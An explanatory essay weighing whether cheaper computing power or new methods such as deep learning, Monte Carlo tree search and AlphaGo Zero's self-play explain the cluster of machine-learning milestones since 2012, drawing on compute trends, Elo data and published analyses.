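# Does growth in computing power and storage explain the recent surge in machine-learning results?

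## The cluster of results and the terms needed to explain it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task through examples or practice, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Arthur Samuel began work in 1949 on a checkers program that adjusted itself from experience, and Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, counts it among the first successful programs of this kind. For decades afterwards, successes were scattered and mostly limited to a single game or a narrow commercial use. From about 2012 they became much more frequent, in tasks as different as naming the objects in photographs, transcribing speech, playing Go and poker, predicting the shapes of proteins, writing software, and proving theorems.

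Computers became much faster and cheaper over the same years, so hardware is an obvious possible explanation for the cluster of results. Researchers also found new methods, collected far larger datasets, spent far more money and picked new problems to work on. We don't yet know how much of the clustering each of these changes explains, and finding out requires a list of what happened and a few exact terms.

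### What happened, and when

The first results came in speech and image recognition, and both used neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training it means changing those strengths repeatedly until its output is close to the right answer. In 2011 a group at Microsoft Research used a network with many layers to cut the error rate on a standard speech benchmark from 24% to about 16%. According to Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, the rate had stayed near 24% for more than a decade, and a clever new idea usually removed 2 to 5% of the errors, while this one removed about 30%. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs classify photographs, with an error rate of 16%, compared with 26% for the nearest rival.

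In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that specialists had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. This was a different sort of achievement because poker has hidden information, meaning that players cannot see each other's cards. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional structure of proteins well enough that Holloway's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* describes it as the solution to a fifty-year-old challenge.

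OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and similar language models, which learn by predicting text, were soon applied to programming and mathematics. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals, whose human finalists are among the best in the world. It won both divisions and solved all five problems in the algorithmic one, including two that none of the twelve humans solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

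Progress in mathematics was faster still. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers, in the summer of 2025. Ten months later AI was settling research problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* lists the results for 2026: the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow in September, 706 results from OpenAI in a single October release, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about how the prime numbers are spread, on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that independent experts confirmed the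 proof the next day.

A list of famous successes makes any cluster of results look more concentrated in time than it was. One earlier exception is TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play (games against itself) and reached world-class strength in 1992, on computers much less powerful than a modern phone. The period after 2012 stands out for the range of tasks at which machine learning succeeded within a few years.

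### Counting the size of a game

Games are the best evidence on the hardware question because their rules are exact, so anyone can calculate, or at least estimate, how large a game is. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to calculate in full.

A position is one arrangement of the pieces, together with whose turn it is. Each of the nine cells in tic-tac-toe can hold a cross, a nought or nothing, which allows 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Many of these can never arise, such as a board with five crosses and no noughts. Excluding them leaves the game's state space, the set of legal positions, which has a size of 5,478.

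The game tree, by contrast, contains every sequence of moves that the rules allow. The first player has nine choices, the second has eight, and so on, which would give 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 games if every game filled the board. Some end early with three in a row, so the exact count is 255,168, or about 47 games for every position. There are many more games than positions because different orders of play can lead to the same position. For instance, crosses in two corners and a nought in the centre can come about with either corner played first.

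The branching factor of a game is the average number of legal moves in a position. A game with *b* choices at each turn that lasts *d* turns has roughly *b* to the power *d* possible courses, so a small difference in the branching factor greatly changes the total. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) applies this to Othello, the disc-flipping game also known as Reversi. With about ten legal moves at each turn and 58 turns, Othello has around 10⁵⁸ possible games, but a state space of only about 10²⁸ positions.

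Such numbers are best compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Plaat puts the size of the state space at 10¹⁸ for checkers, 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Other estimates for chess are about a thousand times lower, but the disagreement hardly matters when the gap between chess and Go is 123 orders of magnitude.

### Solving a game and winning at it

Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play by both sides. Takizawa distinguishes three grades of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins from the opening position, or that the game is a draw, without supplying a way to play. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures that result from the opening and that a computer can carry out with reasonable resources. A strong solution gives the result from every position that could arise. Any laptop can strongly solve tic-tac-toe in a moment. Takizawa's weak solution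 of Othello, which shows that perfect play leads to a draw, required a supercomputer, a modified version of an existing program and much ingenuity in choosing which positions to skip.

Beating the best humans is much easier than solving a game, because a program only has to make fewer mistakes than they do. The checkers program Chinook took the world title from human players in 1994, but researchers did not solve checkers until 2007. Programs have been better than the best humans at chess and Go for years, but nobody has solved either game.

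Solving a game and winning it require very different amounts of hardware. The computation needed to solve a game depends mostly on how many positions it has. A program that only has to win needs good moves in the few positions that a real game passes through, and it is far less obvious how the computation needed to find them grows with the size of the game.

Playing strength itself has a standard measure, the Elo rating, after the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

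1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Take a lead of 200 points. Then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1 / 1.316 is 0.76, so the stronger player should win 76% of the time if there are no draws. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Ratings hold only within the pool of players who produced them, so a chess rating and a Go rating say nothing about which program is the greater achievement.

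Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward and found that they rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power they ran on grew exponentially. Each gain of a given number of points therefore coincided with computing power multiplying by roughly the same factor. The graph alone cannot show how much of the gain came from hardware, because programmers were also improving the software over that period.

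### Compute, memory and where each goes

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. A system uses training compute once, while it learns, and run-time compute afterwards, each time it chooses a move or produces an answer.

Hinton's ImageNet network trained for a week on two GPUs, graphics chips that perform many calculations side by side. Once trained, it needed very little computation to classify another photograph. AlphaGo needed a lot of computation while playing as well as in training. Its largest version played on 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors, and the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reports that this was much more hardware than any earlier Go program used. A single number for "computing power" is therefore a poor way to compare the two systems, because it doesn't separate training from use.

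*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a recent system that used extra computing power both in training and at run time. It started from a small language model that scored 130 points on the 2025 informatics olympiad problems. Further training on selected problems raised the score to 291. At run time, the system generated many solutions to each problem, tested them and revised them, which raised the score to 468, past the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. More than half of the total gain came after training had finished. Both steps needed more than computing power, since the training relied on 22,000 well-chosen problems and the revising on a procedure that someone had to design.

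Measuring training compute takes some guesswork. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes two methods. One counts operations using the design of the network and the length of its training. The other multiplies training time by the speed of the chips and the fraction of that speed the program is assumed to have used, which Epoch AI often set at 10%. Both methods count only the final training run. They leave out the computing used in the failed experiments that led up to it, so published figures understate what cheap computing contributed to a discovery.

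Counts of positions are a poor substitute for counts of operations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The lower count does not mean that AlphaZero used less computation, because it passed each position through a large neural network, which takes many operations.

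Processing speed is how many operations a machine performs in a second, and memory capacity is how much data it can hold ready for use. Tic-tac-toe shows how one can substitute for the other. A program can run through all 255,168 games while keeping only the current line of play in memory, which is never more than nine moves. Or it can store the result of each of the 5,478 positions in a table and look up each move, with almost no calculation during play. Chinook combined the two methods by searching ahead and consulting a stored table of the exact result of every position with eight or fewer pieces.

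### The timing objection

Suppose that better hardware alone explained the surge in results. Hardware has improved exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals. If affordable compute doubles every *T* years, and one task needs *R* times as much as another, the two become feasible *T* × log₂(*R*) years apart. Each factor of ten in *R* takes about 3.3 doublings. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 20 months for training compute before about 2010. At that rate, a factor of ten takes five and a half years, and a task that needs a million times as much compute as another should become feasible about 33 years later.

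Hence the timing objection: *if exponential hardware growth were the whole cause, tasks needing very different amounts of hardware should be reached at widely spaced dates, not together.*

Go's state space is 123 orders of magnitude larger than that of chess. If the compute needed to beat a champion rose in proportion to the state space, getting from chess to Go would take about 680 years with compute doubling every 20 months, and about two centuries with the six-month doubling that Epoch AI found for the years after 2010. It actually took 19 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

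That calculation is plainly wrong somewhere, but the objection does not show where. The objection holds only if the tasks' hardware requirements are far apart, and the size of a state space does not establish that. It also requires that the compute behind any one project grow no faster than hardware improves, which is false once a company buys a thousand times as many chips. And if two tasks need similar amounts of compute, as speech and images may well have done, it is not puzzling that results on them came a year apart.

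The people who did the work also cite more than one cause. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that networks with many layers had mostly disappointed in the 1980s because the computers were too slow, there was too little labelled data, and nobody had a good way to set the connection strengths before training began. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* emphasizes data, and notes that the main planning algorithm in Deep Blue was already fourteen years old when the computer beat Kasparov.

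There are three competing views of the role of hardware. The first is that growth in computing power was the main cause of the surge and that deep learning mattered mainly as a means of turning that power into performance, or, in the words of *performance trends in ai* (2017), "you get out what you put in". The second is that new methods were decisive. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, draws that lesson from a later and simpler version of AlphaGo that surpassed all human players after three days of self-play. The third is that the credit cannot be divided between hardware and methods, because the best methods work well only on large machines and researchers could find them only once computing was cheap enough for extensive trial and error.

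## The view that growth in computing power explains the cluster

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton's main conclusion from seventy years of AI research was that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

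Sutton argues that researchers usually plan as though the computing power available to them will stay constant. On that assumption, almost the only way to improve a program is to build in more human knowledge of the task. This works for a while, but computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and before long a simpler program that can use the extra power outperforms the one built on expert knowledge. He thinks two techniques can make use of any amount of computing power: search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations, and learning.

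In 1997, a chess program that searched deeply on special hardware beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern, "only delayed by a further 20 years". In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical programs that did a lot of computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers have discarded the hand-designed edge detectors of earlier decades.

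These examples are good evidence about which methods work best in the long run, but they don't explain why the results came when they did. Sutton doesn't estimate how much compute any of the tasks needed, so his account would fit just as well if a program had mastered Go in 2005 or in 2035. He also attaches a condition, since by his account researchers needed a good way of using the extra computing power as well as the power itself.

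In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training one neural network with many processors at once. He hoped that 64 processors would be enough to make networks useful, but he writes that "we needed about one million times more computational power, not sixty-four times". By his account, computers that powerful began to appear in about 2008, and neural networks revived. If Dean is right, growth in computing power made a single method practical, which brought many of the tasks that suit it within reach at about the same time.

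Dean credits Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but that cannot be the whole explanation. With a doubling every 20 months, computing power grows about 1,800-fold in the 18 years from 1990 to 2008, which leaves a factor of more than 500 unexplained. Some of that came from graphics chips (GPUs). A neural network spends nearly all its time multiplying large grids of numbers, which GPUs do much faster than ordinary processors. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, put the speed-up at 5 to 15 times in the first attempts and more than 35 times by 2012. At the older pace of hardware progress, a 35-fold gain would have taken eight and a half years. Researchers got it within a few years by moving their programs to a different chip. They could use that chip for images, speech and text alike, which is a good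 hardware reason for results to arrive together.

Dean doesn't give hardware all the credit, though. He says the importance of free software for building neural networks "cannot be overstated", and he points out that researchers posted 32 times as many machine-learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009.

The 2017 essay with the slogan "you get out what you put in" compared progress in several fields. In games, it found that performance, data and computing power all grew exponentially, with no clear jump in performance when deep learning arrived. In image and speech recognition, it did find a jump. Smooth hardware growth doesn't explain a sudden jump well, so the slogan fits games better than it fits the results that began the surge. But the jump in image recognition isn't clear evidence for new methods either, because it came just as networks moved to GPUs.

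The view still has prominent defenders. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". His list of what matters also includes the amount and quality of data.

### AlphaGo with its hardware, data and staff counted

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, the Future of Life Institute published a piece in which the researcher Miles Brundage argued that the program was less surprising than it seemed. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Brundage thought this impressive, but he objected to comparing AlphaGo with earlier Go programs as though they all had the same resources.

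His main evidence was DeepMind's own test of its program AlphaGo. With 48 ordinary processors, one GPU and two seconds to choose each move, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of about 2200, which is amateur strength and only slightly better than the leading earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, its rating was well over 3000, which is professional strength. Hardware alone therefore added at least 800 points. That is roughly 330 points for each factor of ten in GPUs, or 500 for each factor of ten in processors.

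Because the method stayed the same throughout, the AlphaGo test is much better evidence that computing power improves play than any historical trend is. But it varied only run-time compute, so it cannot show how strong AlphaGo would have been with less training.

AlphaGo had advantages besides computing power. DeepMind trained it on a large collection of human games from an online Go server. These games weren't essential, since AlphaGo Zero later learned without them. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. Some experts had expected success soon. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Michael Bowling, who led major work on computer poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

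Brundage concluded that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman Go player ten or twenty years earlier. That seems right, but it shows only that hardware was necessary, not that it was sufficient. Brundage himself highlighted that AlphaGo beat every existing program even with its search switched off, when it chose moves without looking ahead. Run-time hardware cannot explain that strength, which had to come from what the networks had learned, and so from some mixture of training compute, data and method.

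### Ratings and computing power in chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the relationship over a much longer period. They collected ratings and hardware details for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. For Go, they used data since 1990, because few earlier programs had usable hardware records. For each game, they fitted a straight line relating Elo rating to the logarithm of computing power.

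| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs used to fit the line | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points that went with ten times more computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Elo points gained per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Growth in computing power, in orders of magnitude per year | 0.14 | about 0.30 |

"Variation explained" measures how closely the programs cluster around the line. It ranges from 0%, where knowing a program's computing power would not help predict its rating, to 100%, where it would be enough to predict the rating exactly.

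The chess figure is close to the 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed that Deep Blue's designers used when they planned their machine. Under the Elo formula, a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by 10^(242/400), so ten times the computing power went with odds about four times better. The slogan about getting out what you put in is therefore not literally true here, since the odds would rise in proportion to computing power only if each tenfold increase brought 400 points.

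Each year, Go programs improved 2.2 times as fast as chess programs, and their computing power grew about 2.1 times as fast in orders of magnitude. Progress in Go looks unusually rapid, but Go was also the game in which programmers added hardware fastest.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Within one game, yearly gains and yearly hardware growth agree almost automatically, because if ratings and computing power both rise steadily, the slope of the line is one rate divided by the other. The only independent finding is that the two games have similar slopes, and that depends on the units. Thompson and colleagues derived Go ratings from human ranks and handicap stones, using a European Go Federation conversion, so a Go point and a chess point don't represent the same amount of skill. The periods also differ, as the 84 points a year are an average since the 1970s, while the hardware figures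 begin in 1990.

The paper also gives two incompatible totals for the growth of computing power in Go, about a hundred-billion-fold since 1990 in one passage and 390-million-fold in another. The smaller total matches the fitted yearly growth of 0.29 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a 390-million-fold increase takes just under 30 years, which fits the data, but a hundred-billion-fold increase would take 38 years and end in 2028, six years after the paper appeared. The paper's two totals for chess also disagree. One is a hundred-million-fold since 1957, and the other is 140-fold with no starting date. The larger is much closer to what the yearly rate implies.

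### What the correlation cannot separate

The more serious problem is that methods and computing power improved over the same years. Suppose that each factor of ten in computing power really adds *h* points to a program's rating, and that better methods add another *m* points a year. If computing power grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, then a line fitted to ratings and computing power will have a slope of

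*h* + *m*/*g*

and the gains from better methods will look like gains from hardware. In chess *g* is 0.14. If hardware were really worth 135 points per factor of ten and better methods added 15 points a year, the slope would be 135 + 15/0.14, which is 242. That is exactly the slope that Thompson and colleagues found, although in this example better methods produced nearly half of the improvement. The 88% would look just as impressive. It is therefore a mistake to read it as hardware's share of the credit, or to read the other 12% as the share left for algorithms.

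Another weakness of the chess data is that they measure computing power in positions examined per second, which programmers can increase by writing faster code for the same hardware.

Because two rising trends can produce a misleading correlation, Thompson and colleagues also compared changes. If computing power matters, a program with a big increase in hardware over the one before it should show a big increase in rating. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 209 points, although this explained only 24% of the variation. In chess, the gain was 93 points and explained 3% of the variation. The chess relationship was not statistically significant, although the paper states that the relationship was significant in every area. The test is demanding because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. Still, the chess result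 at first looked far stronger than the Go result, and most of that strength came from the shared upward trend.

In Go, computing power leaves half of the variation in program strength unexplained. A typical program lies almost 400 points from the fitted line. At 246 points for each factor of ten, that gap equals the effect of a 40-fold difference in computing power, which leaves plenty of room for differences in method to matter. The largest known improvement in method before AlphaGo was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. Two years later MoGo's developers combined it with supercomputers, partly because the new method could make good use of them, and the cost of Go hardware rose sharply. A simple regression attributes all of the resulting gain in strength to computing power, even though the new method was part of the reason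 for using more of it.

Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power causes better results, and that engineers have tested this directly. US weather forecasters run a calculation for twice as long to see whether a faster computer would improve the forecast. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference. This is convincing evidence that more computing power helps, as AlphaGo's hardware test also showed, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical improvement computing power caused. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much broader claim than one about hardware alone.

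The other three fields in the study gave similar results. Computing power explained 73 to 94% of the variation in weather forecasting errors and 85% of the variation in BP's success at drilling for oil, after allowing for wells getting harder to find. For protein structures the figure was 87%, but only five of about 200 papers gave enough detail to include, and two of the five systems were versions of AlphaFold. Of all the fields in the study, Go had the smallest share of variation explained by computing power.

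### The same question for images and language

Image-recognition researchers release large and small systems in the same year, which makes it easier to separate the effect of computing power from that of methods. Thompson, Greenewald and their co-authors searched 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. On the ImageNet photographs, computing power explained 43% of the variation in error rates. When they added the date as a stand-in for better methods, it explained a further 12%, and the effect of computing power did not weaken. They estimated that three years of better methods had about as much effect as a tenfold increase in computing power.

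They also found steeply diminishing returns. The compute required rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much compute. They forecast that such costs would soon hold deep learning back. Companies have so far avoided that limit partly by spending far more than seemed likely in 2020.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a similar test on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, measuring performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training compute explained only about a third of the variation across all the models, but 80 to 90% of the performance of the best ones. At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5.

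The 5,000-fold figure may be too high. Epoch AI's compute estimates for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the models at the start and end of the comparison, are only about 260-fold apart. Even then, the gain from compute is well above the gain from shared methods. The gap between a third and 80 to 90% matters because a list of famous successes consists almost entirely of record-breaking systems. Compute probably explains more about such a list than about machine learning as a whole.

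### How fast training compute grew, and why

Epoch AI found that training compute doubled every six months after 2010, compared with every 20 months before. An influential OpenAI estimate from 2018 put the doubling time at 3.4 months, but it relied on only about 15 systems, while Epoch AI used more than 120. Epoch AI also found that from about 2015 some large companies were training systems with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the main trend, although the compute used for these systems grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

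The rapid growth has continued. Epoch AI analyzed 428 notable systems from 2010 to 2025 and found that compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

Better hardware accounts for less of the growth in training compute than higher spending does. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the observed rate. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper hardware supplied about a quarter of the increase and extra spending about three quarters. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly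 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Some of the growth in computing power is a result of the surge as well as a cause of it, which complicates the hardware view. Chips get cheaper whether or not machine learning succeeds, but companies multiply their budgets for computing because earlier systems worked.

### How far this answers the timing objection

Faster growth in compute shortens the gaps expected between milestones under the timing objection. If each task in a series needs ten times as much compute as the one before, a new task becomes feasible every 5.5 years when compute doubles every 20 months, but every 1.7 years when it doubles every six months. The first and last of ten such tasks would be 50 years apart at the old rate and 15 years apart at the new one.

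Faster spending brings milestones about three times closer together. That is enough to make a decade look unusually busy, but not to cluster tasks whose computing requirements differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

Perhaps chess and Go never differed that much in the computing power they required. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better, giving it about 7,500 times the computing power. That difference is less than four orders of magnitude, whereas the state spaces of Go and chess differ by 123. If computing power doubles every 20 months, a 7,500-fold increase takes between 21 and 22 years. Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's victories were 19 years apart.

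That is weaker evidence for the hardware view than it looks, because teams tend to use the best hardware they can afford. A well-funded project in 2016 would have used far more computing power than one in 1997 whatever the game required, so the 7,500 may reflect the budgets and chips of the time more than the difficulty of Go.

A better check is to ask whether systems arrived in the order of their compute. These are estimates by Epoch AI:

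| System | Task | Published | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Hinton's team) | Photographs | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| DQN | Atari games | December 2013 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Libratus | Two-player poker | August 2017 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluribus | Six-player poker | July 2019 | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
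| GPT-3 | Language | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | November 2020 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-4 | Language and images | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | Language and images | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

AlphaStar fits the hardware view well. It used more than 200,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, and it's hard to imagine anyone paying for that in 2012. Pluribus doesn't fit at all, because it beat professionals at six-player poker with about a seventh of the compute AlexNet had used seven years earlier, and about 8,000 times less than Libratus had used for the two-player game. Training compute therefore cannot explain why Pluribus appeared in 2019 and not in 2012. The Atari system, which came a year after AlexNet, also used far less compute.

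The game entries span more than seven orders of magnitude in compute, yet all of them appeared within six years. Even with compute doubling every six months, crossing that range should have taken more than twelve years. The individual estimates are rough, particularly for programs that use much of their compute to simulate games, but the errors would have to be enormous for the results to have appeared in the order expected from growth in compute.

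Epoch AI has suggested an explanation that could preserve part of the hardware view, though it is not confident in it. Between 2010 and 2018, researchers may have been running smaller experiments than the available machines allowed. As they saw that bigger neural networks gave better results, they could expand very quickly, and did so until they reached about 10²² operations. Going further required large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed around 2018. The figures are compatible with this explanation. Between 2010 and mid-2020, compute for the largest systems grew 6.9-fold a year, or tenfold every 14 months. At that rate, milestones come between four and five times as close together as at the old rate.

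A stock of unused computing power would also explain why several fields advanced at once, since each could catch up as soon as its researchers adopted neural networks. But in that case the hardware was already there, and the discovery that deep learning could use it set off the surge.

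## The view that new methods explain the cluster

The case for new methods rests on the idea that usable hardware was waiting for them. Suppose a task needs hardware that becomes affordable in year *H* and a method that someone discovers in year *M*. The first success then comes in whichever year is later:

year of success = max(*H*, *M*)

*H* differs from task to task, but tasks that suit the same general method share the same *M*. For example, the hardware for four tasks might become affordable in 1995, 2002, 2008 and 2014. If hardware were the only obstacle, the successes would be spread over 19 years. If all four also need a method that nobody finds until 2012, the first three succeed in 2012 and the last in 2014. The first three succeed together even if they differ in size, because the hardware for all of them was already affordable.

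This explanation works only if the method is general enough to suit many tasks and arrived late, after the hardware for most of them.

In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen describes how methods have become more general. Deep Blue scored chess positions with a formula that combined more than 8,000 factors, such as whether a pawn in front of a rook could move out of its way. None of that was much use outside chess. DeepMind, by contrast, built one neural network that learned to play 49 Atari games. With the older approach, a programmer would have had to work out a strategy for each game. When researchers can move to a new problem by retraining a network instead of doing years of expert work, results can follow each other quickly.

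### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programmers could not simply copy Deep Blue, because nobody knew how to write the scoring formula. Nielsen notes that strong Go players talk about a position having "good shape", and decades of effort failed to turn such judgments into rules. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made the formula unnecessary. It judges a position by playing many quick games from it and counting the wins. Plaat divides each round of the search into four steps:

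1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves it has already tried, picking the most promising one at each turn.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to its records.
3. It plays the game out to the end from there. In the original version, both sides moved at random.
4. It goes back along the path and updates two counts for each move: how often it has tried the move, and how often the move led to a win.

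After perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Most of the ingenuity is in the first step. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is the number of wins, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *C* sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has won 48 games out of 80, and move B 10 out of 20. With *C* = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries B next, despite its lower win rate, because 20 games are too few to rule it out.

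Playouts take far less computation than checking every sequence of moves. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 1.6 billion ways to play the next four moves, while ten thousand playouts of 200 moves each involve only two million moves. However, the program never looks at most of the possibilities, which went against what game programmers had believed since the 1950s. Plaat, a game programmer himself, recalls learning that a program must check every move, since a harmless-looking one can hide an attack.

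GNU Go, a program of the older kind, played at about 10 kyu, a middling amateur rank. Within a few years Monte Carlo programs reached 2 to 3 dan, eleven or twelve ranks higher. Some of the improvement came from hardware, since MoGo's developers soon moved to supercomputers. But the programs then stalled at 4 to 5 dan, despite much work and increasingly fast computers. They got past that level when researchers added neural networks.

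### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, along with random playouts. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used a single network and no playouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the network takes in the stones on the board and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, an estimate of who will win. The search tries moves with a high *p* more often and uses *v* where earlier programs would have played out a game.

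Training started from random connection strengths, so the first games were nonsense. For every move, the program ran 1,600 rounds of search, taking about 0.4 seconds, and recorded the share of rounds it had spent on each option, π. These shares are usually a much better guide than *p*, because the search has looked ahead. At the end of the game the program recorded the winner, *z*, as +1 or −1. It then adjusted the network to reduce

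(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme connection strengths. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its move probabilities come closer to those of the search. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and these give the network better moves to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. It played on four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

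The drop in the computing power used in matches is strong evidence that new methods explain the gains. On the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to Go programs, a twelvefold cut in computing power corresponds to a loss of about 265 points, yet playing strength rose. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit mainly "the algorithmic change", though they say that AlphaGo's earlier gains in efficiency came from hardware.

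A controlled comparison in the paper is more informative than the match. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and gave each the same search and five seconds a move. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network, raised the rating by more than 600 Elo points. Replacing two separate networks with one added about another 600. In the earlier study, Go ratings rose by 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the two changes together would match an increase of almost five orders of magnitude. This is only a rough estimate because the two rating scales differ, but both gains were plainly large.

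### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been arguing for years with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance, and whether one system could rapidly outgrow the combined abilities of the rest of the world. They also disagreed about how much a better design can achieve by itself, which bears directly on what explains the cluster of past results. As Yudkowsky recalls, Hanson expected design to matter less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies.

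AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go theory that people had built up over centuries, yet it played better than its predecessor. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than the earlier program's. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky attributes this to improving and simplifying the architecture.

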